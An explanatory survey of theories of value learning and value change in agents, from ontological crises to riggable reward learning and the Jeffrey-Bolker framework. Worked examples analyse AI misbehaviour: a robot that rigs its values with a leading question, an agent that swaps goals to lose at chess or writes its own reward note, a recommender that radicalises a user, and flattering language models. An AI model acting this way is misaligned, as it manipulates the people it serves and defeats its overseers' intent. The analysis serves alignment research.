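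Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, gives a small example. A fair coin decides whether the topic is animals or tools. Each of three words is then one of two animals or one of two tools, chosen at random. Every word contains two bits of information, one for the topic and one for the choice within it. Two words together contain only three bits, because they share a topic. Suppose that a visitor asks for the first two words:

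| How the notebooks are organised | Bits fetched |
|---|---|
| One notebook for each complete word | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| A topic notebook tagged with all three words, and one notebook for each choice | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| The same topic notebook, but tagged only with words 2 and 3 | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 |

In the last case, the notebook for the first word must also include the topic, so the clerk fetches the topic twice. The best arrangement keeps the topic separate from the individual choices and tags it with exactly the words it concerns.

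Eisenstat proved that any two systems of latents that come close enough to the best possible score for every set of questions must approximately correspond, though not necessarily one to one. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat discusses models of a random walk, a quantity that goes up or down at random at each step. He expects that a few variables in one good model will together determine each variable in another. If so, a utility that depended on one old concept might have to depend on several new ones, but the agent could still calculate it.

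Demski points out that some data can't be organised this well even approximately, and that the theory ignores how long a clerk takes to work out the answer from the notebooks. Eisenstat wants less artificial examples. In one of his current examples, each observation is the sum of rolls of several biased dice, and the hidden biases are the concepts to recover.

Kirchner tried the scoring method on small language models. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal activity using only a few features at a time, and from principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. The autoencoder features scored better on the openings of children's stories, but those from principal component analysis scored better on a task that required tracking which of 50 words had come first. Kirchner had not yet tested whether two separately trained autoencoders with good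 scores find the same concepts. That test would be more informative about values, because a value can be carried from one model to another only if both contain the relevant concept.

### Utilities over computations

Kosoy's *infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) takes a different approach, based on the infra-Bayesian theory of agents that have only partial knowledge of the world. Its hypotheses describe both the physical world and the computations that world is running, and the agent's utility depends only on the computations. If a person's mind is a computation, an agent that values it can go on valuing it after its model of the world changes from atoms to quantum fields, as long as the new physics still runs the same computation. The approach suits values about minds better than values about diamond. Awkwardly, the agent can never prefer that fewer computations run, so it could not simply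 want a computation that amounts to suffering to stop.

### Whether any of this creates new values

All these models take the agent's values as given and describe how to preserve them when its picture of the world changes. The robot in the corridor acquires a utility for a middle square it had never thought about, but that utility is an average of two it already had. A translated utility can never be higher than the highest old one or lower than the lowest.

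The delivery robot shows how this differs from value formation. Suppose its old model has the states "parcel on the way", with a utility of 0, and "parcel delivered", with a utility of 10. It then learns to distinguish a parcel travelling by road from one travelling across a lawn. Both new states correspond to "parcel on the way", so both get a utility of 0. The robot now has the concept of a lawn but doesn't care about lawns, and no improvement in the translation would change that.

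Condensation goes a little further, since Demski emphasises that new latents need not be definable in terms of the concepts an agent already has. It can therefore describe an agent acquiring a truly new concept, but it doesn't assign that concept any utility.

New values could enter where translating an agent's old values into its new picture of the world doesn't give a single answer. If an agent values an old concept that turns out to cover two different things, its old utility function may not determine whether it should value both, only one or neither. De Blanc suggested a more general version of this problem, in which designers assign utilities to only some of a model's states and the agent has to generalise to the rest. His paper doesn't explain how the agent should do this.

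## Agents that learn their own utility function

De Blanc's agent knows its utilities and has to adapt them to a new model of the world, but people often don't know their utilities. Someone who has never eaten a mango can't say how many apples she would trade for one. Economists and AI researchers have modelled such agents by treating the utility function as an unknown that the agent can investigate like any other.

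### Finding out what you like

The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot presented *adaptive utility* at a symposium in 1974 and published it the next year. In their model, the utility of an outcome x depends on a parameter θ that describes the agent's tastes, and she is uncertain about θ. She rates an action a by averaging over tastes as well as outcomes:

EU(a) = Σ P(θ) × P(x | a) × u(x | θ), summed over the tastes θ and the outcomes x

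When she experiences an outcome, she finds out something about how much she likes it, and she uses Bayes' rule to revise P(θ).

Say her usual lunch is worth 5. A new dish is worth either 8 or 0, and she considers both equally likely. For a single lunch, the new dish has an expected utility of 4, so she should order the usual. But if she will eat there for ten days, she should try the new dish on the first day. If she likes it, she orders it every day and gets 80 in total. If she doesn't, she gets 0 that day, then goes back to the usual and gets 45 over the other nine. Trying the new dish therefore has an expected utility of 62.5, compared with 50 for never trying it.

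One tasting is rarely enough for an agent to learn whether she likes a dish, since the cook may have had a bad day. In *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, Cyert and DeGroot (1987) describe early exploration as an investment in information. They add that the more an agent explores early on, the sooner she can determine her utility function.

The model can also explain some choices that look inconsistent as the result of learning. A woman might order the new dish on Monday and refuse it on Tuesday because she learned at Monday's lunch that she dislikes it. Her choices don't require a random utility function, which is how other theorists had allowed for inconsistent choices, as Cyert and DeGroot (1987) recount in *Adaptive Utility*.

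She has to list her possible tastes and give them probabilities before she tries anything. Some philosophers think this is impossible for experiences that transform a person. The model also assumes that her taste θ existed before lunch, and that lunch reveals it without changing it.

### Dewey's value learner

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, applied a similar idea to an agent like AIXI. Whereas Wyeth and Hutter give AIXI a single utility function over histories, Dewey's agent has a pool of candidates, and the probability of each depends on the whole history h of actions and percepts. After the evidence e so far, the agent takes the action

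a* = argmax_a Σ P(h | e, a) × [ Σ P(U | h) × U(h) ]

The outer sum is over the histories that might follow, and the inner sum is over the candidate utility functions U. For each history, the agent calculates how probable each candidate would be given that history, then averages the utilities the candidates assign to it, weighted by those probabilities.

Suppose the delivery robot doesn't know whether its job is to deliver quickly or carefully, and considers the two equally likely. Quick delivery is worth 10 if that is the job, and careful delivery is worth 2 if that is the job. Delivering the wrong way is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, it should deliver quickly, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5. If it first asks the customer and gets an honest answer, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, so it asks.

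The result depends on using P(U | h), which takes the answer into account. A robot that used its present probabilities instead would reason that if the customer says "care", it will deliver carefully, which it now values at only 0.5 × 2 = 1. If she says "speed", it will deliver quickly, which it now values at 5. Asking would then be worth 3 on average, and the robot would decide not to ask. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) calls this mistake the naive "cake or death" problem, after an agent that can't decide whether morality requires it to bake someone a cake or kill them.

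So the agent has to judge its future actions by the utilities it will hold then. The agent that swallowed the staples pill did the same, but a value learner's probabilities come from a fixed rule. *value learners and wireheading*, a commentary on Dewey's paper, points out that this rule defines which actions and observations may change the utility function. If the rule gives no weight to swallowing a pill, the agent gains nothing by swallowing one. A careless rule could still give it a reason to do so.

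Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* in 2016. In this model, a machine tries to maximise a person's utility function. The person knows this function, but the machine has to learn about it from what she does.

### Felt reward as evidence

An agent that learns its own values needs evidence about them. It isn't obvious what that evidence would be for a person, since facts about the world don't seem to imply anything about what she should want. In 2024, Wentworth and Lorell proposed that the evidence is felt reward, such as the pleasure or disgust that the brain produces in response to food. In their proposal, a person uses reward to update her beliefs about her values, as she would use any other evidence, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning reward changes behaviour directly.

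The proposal predicts that people will discount a reward when they know of another cause for it. Suppose a woman tries escamoles, a Mexican dish of ant larvae, and feels disgust. Before tasting it, she thought she was equally likely to value the dish or not. If disgust has a probability of 0.8 when she doesn't value a dish and 0.1 when she does, her probability that she doesn't value this one rises to 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89. Now suppose she remembers that people have a built-in aversion to insects, which would cause disgust nine times in ten whatever her values were. Disgust then has a probability of 0.98 if she doesn't value the dish and 0.91 if she does, so her probability rises only to about 0.52. Lorell compares this to noticing that the sprinklers are on, which makes a wet pavement weaker evidence of rain.

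These beliefs would have to be about something. In a sequel, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell say that a person's values are whatever consistent valuation best compresses her reward signals, allowing the shortest description of them. No object corresponds to Harry Potter, but readers can still learn about him, because thousands of pages are easier to summarise as descriptions of one boy. They acknowledge that this is an empirical claim, since people wouldn't have values in this sense if nobody's reward signals could be compressed this way.

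Under this definition, a person's values have changed if two valuations, one for before and one for after, summarise the record of rewards better than any single one. This can happen when a pregnant woman's body starts to produce different rewards. But someone who pursues power and finds that he can't bear to hurt people for it may have learned what he valued all along. One commenter raised the case of rats that dislike very salty food until they are short of salt and then seek it out. The reply was that if "keep the body in balance" summarises both periods best, the rats' values never changed.

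Deciding which signals to ignore is harder. Wentworth and Lorell treat a drug rush as interference, like a television screen turning blue, but a commenter objects that some people sincerely say they love the drug. In the discussion at *reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values*, a reader describes a sadist who enjoys hurting people and refuses to do it. Wentworth and Lorell reply that they don't mean one value outweighing another. On their account, he could explain away the pleasure as a quirk of his reward system, like the aversion to insects, but he could also explain away his reluctance as the product of a strict upbringing. As with the tea drinker, something besides the signals has to favour one explanation over the other, and choosing by compression may not select the one he would endorse.

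In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz argues that an agent's values lie partly in how it lays out the possibilities, as well as in the rewards and expected values it explicitly represents. For example, a person who never thinks of stealing may have no estimate of theft's value to update.

### Leading questions

Unlike the diner, who can't control what evidence the lunch and the larvae provide, the delivery robot may be able to choose what evidence it gets. Suppose it can ask the customer a neutral question, which she answers honestly, or a leading one, to which she always replies "speed".

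If the robot's rule treats any answer as settling its values, the leading question is worth 10, because the robot will end up certain that speed is the right aim, and speed is the aim it can serve best. The neutral question is worth only 6, so the robot asks the leading one. If the rule instead takes into account that the customer would have said "speed" either way, the answer to the leading question is no evidence and the probabilities stay at one half. Quick delivery is then worth 5 after the leading question, so the robot asks the neutral one. Both versions of the robot follow Dewey's formula and differ only in P(U | h).

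Armstrong proposes a condition that rules out the first robot, which he calls *conservation of expected ethics*. For every candidate U and every action a, the expected later probability of U must equal its present probability:

E[P(U) after a] = P(U) now

The neutral question satisfies this because it moves the probability of speed to 1 or 0 with equal chance, which averages 0.5. The leading question always moves it to 1.

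Breaking the condition can also make an agent avoid learning. Suppose the robot can predict that the customer will say "care", but its rule leaves the probabilities at one half until she says it. Asking is worth 2 and not asking is worth 5, so the robot prefers not to ask.

The condition isn't quite strong enough. Suppose that on some days speed is the easy aim, worth 10, and care is the hard one, worth 2, while on other days it is the reverse. The robot will learn which kind of day it is before it delivers, and it knows that the customer always names the harder aim. Before it learns the kind of day, she is equally likely to name either aim, so asking doesn't change the average probability of each. But the robot gets only 2 if it asks, while it can expect 5 from serving the easy aim without asking. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact, including the fact that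 speed is easy today.

He also describes an *indifferent* agent, which maximises one utility function until a permitted change and another afterwards. It gains nothing by blocking or causing the change, so it won't manipulate people into changing its values, but it also has no reason to find out what its values should be.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, gave the problem a general theory. Their reward functions R score complete histories, so they do the work of utility functions. A learning process is a rule that gives P(R | h) for every complete history h. Averaging the candidates by these probabilities gives the *expected reward function* for that history:

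e(h) = Σ P(R | h) × R, summed over the candidates R

A process is *unriggable* if, from any point, the average of e(h) over the histories that might follow is the same whatever policy the agent adopts. Otherwise it is *riggable*. The leading question makes the robot's learning riggable because the average is an even mixture of speed and care under one policy and speed alone under another.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if it amounts to learning about the environment. There must be some way of assigning reward functions to possible environments μ, in advance and independently of what the agent does, such that

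P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over the environments μ

Otherwise it is *influenceable*.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate both definitions with a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on the answer of the first parent she asks. Banking is worth 10 and medicine is worth 1. If her parents always agree, and either answer is equally likely, her learning is uninfluenceable because both parents report the same fact. If she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", her learning is riggable because she can choose her career by choosing whom to ask.

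If each parent's answer is like a separate fair coin toss, her learning is unriggable but influenceable. It is unriggable because "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely whichever parent she asks, so she can't shift the average. It is influenceable because, in an environment where her mother would say "banker" and her father "doctor", the answer depends on whom she asks. The two answers can't both report a fact about which career is right in that environment, because only one career can be right there.

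Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent cannot change the average of its later beliefs about the environment by choosing how to gather evidence. The converse holds only in a weaker form. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has the same expected reward functions as some uninfluenceable process. An agent that maximises either will behave the same way.

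The equivalent process can assign strange reward functions to environments. In the coin-toss family, it assigns 1.5 × R_banker − 0.5 × R_doctor to the environment where both parents say "banker", 1.5 × R_doctor − 0.5 × R_banker where both say "doctor", and 0.5 × R_banker + 0.5 × R_doctor where they disagree. A child who hears "banker" from one parent thinks the other is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the two possible assignments average to R_banker. The algebra works, but these assignments are not plausibly a fact that her parents were reporting.

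An unriggable process can still have very bad results. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets 1 if it wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the goals, so that it gets 1 if its opponent wins. Swapping leaves the chance of each goal at one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps. Armstrong's stronger condition would rule this out, because if the coin lands heads, the swap is certain to change the agent's goal.

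An agent with a riggable learning process may also give up reward under *every* candidate reward function in order to steer what it learns. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads to this, and that every riggable process does under some relabeling of its reward functions.

They demonstrated the problems with simple learning agents on a grid of 12 squares, where a banker gets a reward of 10 for reaching the money and a doctor gets a reward of 1 for reaching the stethoscope. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct.

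- When the agent knew that its mother would say "banker", it still walked over to ask her before going to the money. It scored 9.5, though going straight there would have scored 9.9.
- When both parents would say "doctor", the agent asked neither. It stayed undecided and took the money, which by its own reckoning was worth 4.9. By the correct standard it scored −0.1, and the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.
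- When each parent's answer was a separate coin toss, the agent asked its father, who was nearer. It expected 5.2 but averaged only 2.45 by its mother's standard.

Armstrong and colleagues avoid these failures by tying the reward function to a counterfactual. An agent that must maximise whatever reward someone writes on a note an hour from now can write the note itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it must instead maximise what someone *would have written* had nobody switched it on. Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable this way. But they admit that a process people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to settle a great deal beforehand.

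### When the person changes

In the grid, the correct career stays fixed while the agent asks about it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption for the people whom AI systems serve. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, which has states s, actions a, probabilities of moving between states and a reward for each move. A *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* adds a set Θ of cognitive states θ, which cover anything that affects how the person evaluates things, such as her beliefs, preferences and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), and the AI system's actions affect the person as well as the world:

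T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) = the probability that action a leads to state s′ and cognitive state θ′

The same event can now be good according to one of her reward functions and bad according to another. Carroll and colleagues call a process *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal according to every reward function the person could come to have.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He rates being shown them at −100 before he is converted and +100 afterwards. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, converting him is worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 after three rounds, and another 100 each round after that. They prove that, in a broad class of cases with two cognitive states, if the person's long-run average rating is higher after an irreversible change than it could be without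 one, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring the change about.

A shorter planning horizon can remove that incentive but create others. For example, clickbait raises a user's rating immediately and erodes her trust only later, so a system that plans one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for whose preferences should count:

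| Standard | Which preferences judge each step | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Any manipulation pays if she approves afterwards |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | It can lock her in, or make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had at that step without the system | The system can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her badly |
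| Constrained real-time | Those she has at that step, with the system barred from altering how they develop | Often little is allowed except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, looking one step ahead | Quick manipulation such as clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody picks as correct | Somebody has to pick, and serving that set can still drive her away from it |
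| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as good as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

A system that optimizes initial reward can change a person's preferences and then keep acting on the old ones. This fault is easy to overlook because a system that ignores such changes would seem to have no reason to cause them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so the system encourages him to write. Once Derek lives as a poet he hates it, but the system keeps encouraging him even though he now rates each step at −10.

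Carroll and colleagues argue that existing training methods come close to some of these standards. Training recommender systems on clicks resembles real-time reward. Training a language model on people's judgments of its finished answers resembles final reward, which would help explain why such models flatter their users. These correspondences depend on simplifications. The examples are also tiny, but one counterexample is enough to show that a standard can fail.

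ParetoUD, one of two standards that Carroll and colleagues propose, is the only one of the eight that guarantees that none of the person's possible selves will be worse off than if the system didn't exist. Among the policies that meet this condition, it rules out any policy if another is at least as good by every reward function and better by at least one. In Bob's case, it allows the system to do nothing.

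### What a true utility function could be

The robot that expects only 5 from its leading question assumes there is a right answer, which the question could fail to elicit. This is reasonable if the customer already has a settled preference. It is much less clear what the right answer would be when the utility function is meant to be the robot's own. Armstrong defines a moral fact as a fact that the agent's program treats as relevant to its morality. By that definition, if the designers decided that the customer's answer determines the robot's values, the robot that expects 10 makes no mistake. It will have the first utility function afterwards and will score well by it. We can still object that it manipulated the customer, but only by appealing to something outside the designers' rule, such as what they hoped the rule would track.

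The same is true of the child and her parents. Armstrong and colleagues had to declare the mother's answer correct before they could say that their agents lost reward. Their counterfactual method also needs someone to choose what would have happened by default, and if the default had been to ask the father, a different career would have been correct in some families.

Wentworth and Lorell appeal to the person's reward signals rather than to a designer's decision, but those signals depend partly on her surroundings. A commenter on their sequel imagines growing up among children with a puritan work ethic and coming to feel good about dutiful work, whereas other parents might have taught the same child to enjoy puzzles. Compression could identify either adult's values, but it can't show that only one of them learned the child's true values, or help someone decide which of the two to become.

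Dewey's agent also can't come to value anything outside its pool of candidate utility functions, so a robot whose pool covers only speed and care will never value lawns. One could put every computable utility function in the pool, as Solomonoff did with hypotheses about the world, but someone would still have to decide what counts as evidence for each.

Carroll and colleagues find no standard without a serious fault, even though they assume that the system knows every reward function a person could have and exactly how each one arises. They also point out that, with the same mathematics, Bob could be a boy who hates his first piano lesson and loves playing once he has learned. Most people would approve of the piano teacher and object to the recommender. To justify this, they would have to cite something that the states, probabilities and rewards leave out, such as whether anyone deceived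 Bob or whether he had a say in what he became.

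## Agents that work out their values in finer detail

Dewey's value learner and the people in Carroll and colleagues' models can only end up with utility functions that somebody listed beforehand. Most people have no such list. A woman offered a job in another city may have a rough idea of how much she would like it, and a better one after considering different ways the move could go. To model her, we need a theory in which an agent can value a roughly described option now and more exact versions of it later. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey published such a theory in 1965, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved its main theorem.

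### Valuing propositions

Savage's version of expected utility theory keeps states of the world, outcomes and acts apart. In Jeffrey's theory, all three are *propositions*, claims that can be true or false, such as "it is raining", "the parcel arrives late" and "I take the bridge". The agent gives each proposition a probability and a desirability. If p₁, …, pₙ are the different ways in which p could be true, then

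Des(p) = Σ P(pᵢ | p) × Des(pᵢ), summed over those ways

For the delivery robot, "I take the bridge" has a desirability of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, the same as its expected utility. But the 10 no longer has to be final. It might be the average of two equally likely cases, with an early parcel worth 12 if the customer is at home and 8 if she is out. The robot can keep dividing propositions this way without ever reaching a complete description of the world, but a proposition must have the same desirability however the robot divides it.

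Savage defines an act as any assignment of outcomes to states, so his agent must rank some absurd acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* mentions an act that, if the weather is cold, results in drinking lemonade in hot weather. Jeffrey's agent ranks only propositions it considers possible. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* recommends his framework for embedded agents partly for this reason, and partly because the agent can have beliefs about itself, including about what it will do. Some philosophers see that second feature as a fault. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Isaac Levi argued in 1991 that probabilities for one's own acts make no sense, and James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz replied in 2002 that deliberation often needs them.

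Bolker's theorem does for this framework what von Neumann and Morgenstern's does for lotteries. It assumes that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that every proposition can be divided further. It also has two less familiar axioms:

- **Averaging.** If p and q can't both be true, "p or q" is never better than both of them or worse than both.
- **Impartiality.** Suppose an agent is indifferent between p and q, which can't both be true, and r is a better proposition that is incompatible with either. If the agent is also indifferent between "p or r" and "q or r", it must consider p and q equally likely, since otherwise the less likely one would leave a better chance of r. The axiom requires the same indifference for every other proposition put in place of r.

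Jeffrey admitted that he included impartiality because the proof needed it. An agent that satisfies all these conditions acts as though it had probabilities and desirabilities that obey his equation. However, unless its desirabilities are unbounded, more than one set of probabilities will fit its preferences, and these sets may differ on which of two propositions is more likely. An observer who knew all of the agent's preferences might therefore still be unable to work out its beliefs.

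### Values without a utility function

Demski argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) that Jeffrey's theory describes rational preferences better than a view he calls *reductive utility*. On that view, a possible world is a complete physical description of the universe, and the agent has a computable function that assigns a utility to each world. If the agent cares about beauty, this function has to compute how beautiful a world is from a list of particle positions.

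Demski keeps expectations without basing them on complete worlds. An agent can value "my friend recovers" without valuing any complete world in which the friend recovers, as long as its valuations satisfy Jeffrey's equation. *Probability is real and value is complex* makes the similar point that people compare events fairly easily but can hardly compare descriptions of entire worlds.

In Demski's main example, an agent gets 10 if it ever pushes a button and −10 if it never does. No program can calculate this utility from a full record of the agent's days, because if the agent never pushes the button, the program will search forever. But the agent can still value its situation from the probability that it will ever push the button. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never push the button, 1/4 that it will do so on day 1, 1/8 on day 2, and so on. Its situation is worth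 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. After three days without a push, the probability that it will ever push the button has fallen to 1/9, and its situation is worth about −7.8. Pushing the button is always worth 10, so the agent should push it immediately.

Demski prefers a version that replaces Jeffrey's axioms with the standard a logical inductor meets. The agent can revise its valuations freely as it thinks, provided nobody can easily exploit them through bets. Its utilities are then estimates, but there may be no utility function for them to estimate.

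Different inductors may settle on different prices for a sentence that nobody can ever prove or refute. If valuations behave the same way, two coherent agents could think forever and end up with different values without either making a mistake. That would be closer to forming values than to learning them, though Demski's essay doesn't prove any theorem about this possibility.

Coherent valuations can still lead to bad behaviour. If waiting has some benefit, Demski's agent could put off pushing the button forever while always believing that it would probably push it later. Demski regards this as an alignment problem because people might strongly object to a system that did this.

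In a critical review published with the essay, the reviewer agrees that agents shouldn't have to define their utilities in terms of physics, but doubts that Jeffrey's framework is enough to solve the problem. A full solution would have to specify the language of the propositions and how observations change their desirability. The reviewer adds that infra-Bayesian physicalism addresses the same problem and keeps the utility function. The review also changes the button example so that someone picks a computer program at random and the agent pushes the button when the program finishes. No algorithm can compute the probability that the program ever finishes, so the agent can't compute its expected utility either.

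Demski replied that he wanted to allow for people whose values come from several pictures of the world and who may never finish reconciling them. That is a good reason to want such a theory, but the reviewer is right that the essay doesn't provide one.

### The value of refining an act

In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) use the Jeffrey–Bolker framework to prove when an agent should think about its values before acting. They wanted a result for values similar to I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free information about the world never lowers an agent's expected utility.

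The agent starts with a short list of acts and a utility for each. It *refines* an act A by using a distinction it hadn't considered before to divide A into two narrower acts, A-and-B₁ and A-and-B₂, and then valuing each. For example, it might divide "take the job" into "take the job and live near the office" and "take the job and commute". It can repeat this step to make finer divisions. The list can also include a catch-all act, "something I haven't thought of", which the agent refines when it thinks of something new.

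Before refining A, the agent doesn't know what distinction it will find. But it has a probability distribution over the results, namely the utilities u₁ and u₂ that it will give the two versions and the probabilities p₁ and p₂ that it will assign to them. London and Mohseni require this distribution to satisfy the *refinement reflection principle*:

U₀(A) = E[ (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂) / (p₁ + p₂) ]

U₀(A) is the agent's present utility for A, and the fraction is the utility the agent will give A after refining A. The principle therefore requires the agent's present utility for A to equal the average of the utilities it might reach by thinking.

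They prove that if A is one of the agent's best acts, and there is some chance that its two versions differ in value, then refining A first has strictly higher expected utility than choosing A now. An agent that chooses A without refining it gets an average of the two versions' values, with some weight on each. An agent that refines A first can pick the better version, which is worth more than that average whenever the two values differ.

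Suppose an agent values an act at 5. With probability one half, it will find that the act has two equally likely versions worth 8 and 2. Otherwise, it will find that both versions are worth 5. The average is 5 in both cases, so the agent satisfies the principle. If it refines first, it will choose the version worth 8 in the first case and get 5 in the second, so refining is worth

0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5

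The gain of 1.5 comes entirely from being able to choose. "I take the bridge" also has a good version and a worthless one, but the robot gains nothing by distinguishing them because it can't choose whether the bridge is open. Refining an inferior act can also be pointless. If an act worth 1 can only turn out to have versions worth 2 and 0, the robot will still choose an act worth 5.

### When to stop

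By the same theorem, refining again is worthwhile if the agent still thinks that the versions of its best act might differ in value. Without a cost for thinking, the agent might never act, so London and Mohseni add a fixed cost c for each refinement. They also assume that the expected gain shrinks with each refinement, towards zero. The agent should continue as long as the next expected gain is at least c. If the expected gains are 1.5, 0.6 and 0.2 and each refinement costs 0.5, the agent should refine twice, for a net expected gain of 2.1 − 1.0 = 1.1.

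The rule depends on gains shrinking, and in some problems they don't. For example, the woman with the job offer might learn little by distinguishing two neighbourhoods until she also distinguishes two schools. If the first distinction is worth 0.1 and the second is then worth 2, she would not start if she followed the rule, although making both would bring a net gain of 1.1. To do better, she would have to estimate the value of a series of thoughts before having any of them.

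### Dilemmas

Refinement can also help an agent whose values conflict. Suppose the woman cares about her career and her family and can't weigh one against the other. Taking the job scores 8 for career and 3 for family, and staying scores 5 and 6. Levi handled such dilemmas by considering every possible weighting of the two values. Here, some weightings favour the job and others favour staying, so both options remain acceptable.

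She then divides the job into two equally likely versions:

| Option | Career | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Take the job and bring the family | 9 | 7 |
| Take the job and go alone | 7 | −1 |
| Stay | 5 | 6 |

Bringing the family is the best option by both values, so she can choose it without deciding how much career matters compared with family. Such an option would also help someone who thinks it is wrong in itself to trade one of the values against the other, as some followers of Kant think about human dignity and money.

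London and Mohseni's theorem about dilemmas is weak, however. It assumes that the agent's probability distribution already allows for versions that win on every value, and concludes that the probability of finding one is above zero, which could mean one in a million. The theorem shows that refinement can resolve a dilemma without any weighting, but gives no reason to expect that it will.

### Games and bargains

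In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is always the other's loss. London and Mohseni prove that when one player refines an act in such a game, the players' combined payoff becomes positive on average, assuming they reach the equilibrium where that payoff is highest.

Suppose act A gives Player 1 a payoff of 2 and Player 2 a payoff of −2, and Player 1 will choose it whatever Player 2 does. Player 1 then finds that A has two versions. Each player gets 1 more than expected from one version and 1 less from the other. If the same version is better for both players, Player 1 chooses it and the payoffs are 3 and −1. If they do better with different versions, Player 1 chooses the one that is better for her and the payoffs are 3 and −3. If the two cases are equally likely, the combined payoff averages 1.

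Player 2 gains nothing on average in this example because Player 1 makes all the choices. If the two players always favoured different versions, the combined payoff would stay at zero. London and Mohseni rule this out in their proof by assuming that details that are good for one player don't tend to be bad for the other. They also assume that the two versions are interchangeable beforehand, but they leave both conditions out of the statement of the theorem. The first condition is reasonable for people who have described their conflict too crudely, but much less so for enemies who care about hurting each other.

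London and Mohseni's main example is a conflict of the more hopeful kind. An arborist and a baker find a rare orange. Each thinks of only two possibilities, dividing it somehow or fighting over it, and expects to do equally well either way. Then they realise that the arborist wants the seeds, to grow more trees, and the baker wants the rind for pastries. If each values the whole orange at 1, cutting it in half gives each 0.5. If the arborist takes the fruit and the baker takes the rind, each gets 1.

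They generalise this using John Nash's bargaining solution, which selects the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. They conclude that both parties gain on average from discovering that the good has two parts, and that the gains are larger when the parties want different things. If the baker and the arborist both wanted only the rind, they would gain nothing from the discovery.

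London and Mohseni's proof assumes that when more deals become possible, Nash's solution never leaves either party worse off, which is false in general. Suppose a fight would leave each party with −0.5, and that the fruit makes up 90% of the orange's value to the arborist and 60% of its value to the baker. Nash's solution then gives the arborist about 97% of the fruit, and gives the baker the rind and the rest of the fruit. The arborist gets about 0.88 and the baker about 0.42, which is less than the 0.5 the baker would get from half an orange. This example ignores London and Mohseni's assumption that each extra piece is worth slightly less than the last, but a small effect of that kind would barely change the figures.

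The result about averages still holds if neither party has an advantage beforehand. Two positive numbers whose product is at least c² have a sum of at least 2c, so the new deal can't lower the parties' total gain. If each is equally likely to end up in the baker's position, each can expect half of any increase, though whoever does end up there would have preferred not to discuss the rind.

### Whether refinement changes any values

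The arborist wanted seeds all along, and the baker wanted rind. They discovered a better way to get what they wanted, without acquiring a new value. It is less clear whether the worked example involves a new value, because London and Mohseni's model doesn't explain why the two versions are worth 8 and 2.

London and Mohseni compare their agent with an ideal one that has already valued every act in full detail. They define the ordinary agent's utilities as the ideal agent's utilities restricted to a coarser list. On this definition, an agent that refines an act discovers utilities that were already settled. But the theorem would also hold for an agent that made up the 8 and the 2 while thinking, as long as it satisfied the reflection principle.

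The principle requires that an agent not expect its valuation of an act to rise or fall. Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics is a similar requirement for value learners. This is sensible when the agent trusts its later judgement. If the woman knows that she will think less of the job once she has considered the commute, she should think less of it now. But suppose she values the job at 5 and expects that, after brooding over it late at night, she will value its two versions at 4 and 0. If she doesn't trust that mood, she has no reason to lower her valuation in advance, and by her present standards she should decide before she starts brooding. The theorem doesn't apply to her, because she expects a change that she doesn't regard as learning.

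### Preferences that depend on what comes to mind

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?!*, model preferences that can change in a predictable direction. They suggest that an agent's preferences depend on which properties of the options currently motivate it. Let M be the set of these properties. The agent also has a *weighing relation*, a fixed ranking of combinations of properties. It likes x at least as much as y in state M if and only if

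{the properties in M that x has} ranks at least as high as {the properties in M that y has}

In one example, an agent chooses among four cakes, each either sweet or not and either healthy or not. The agent's weighing relation ranks sweet and healthy first, then only healthy, then only sweet, then neither.

| What motivates the agent | Preferences |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | Sweet healthy, then non-sweet healthy, then sweet unhealthy, then non-sweet unhealthy |
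| Sweetness only | Both sweet cakes equally, then both others |
| Health only | Both healthy cakes equally, then both others |
| Neither | Indifferent among all four |

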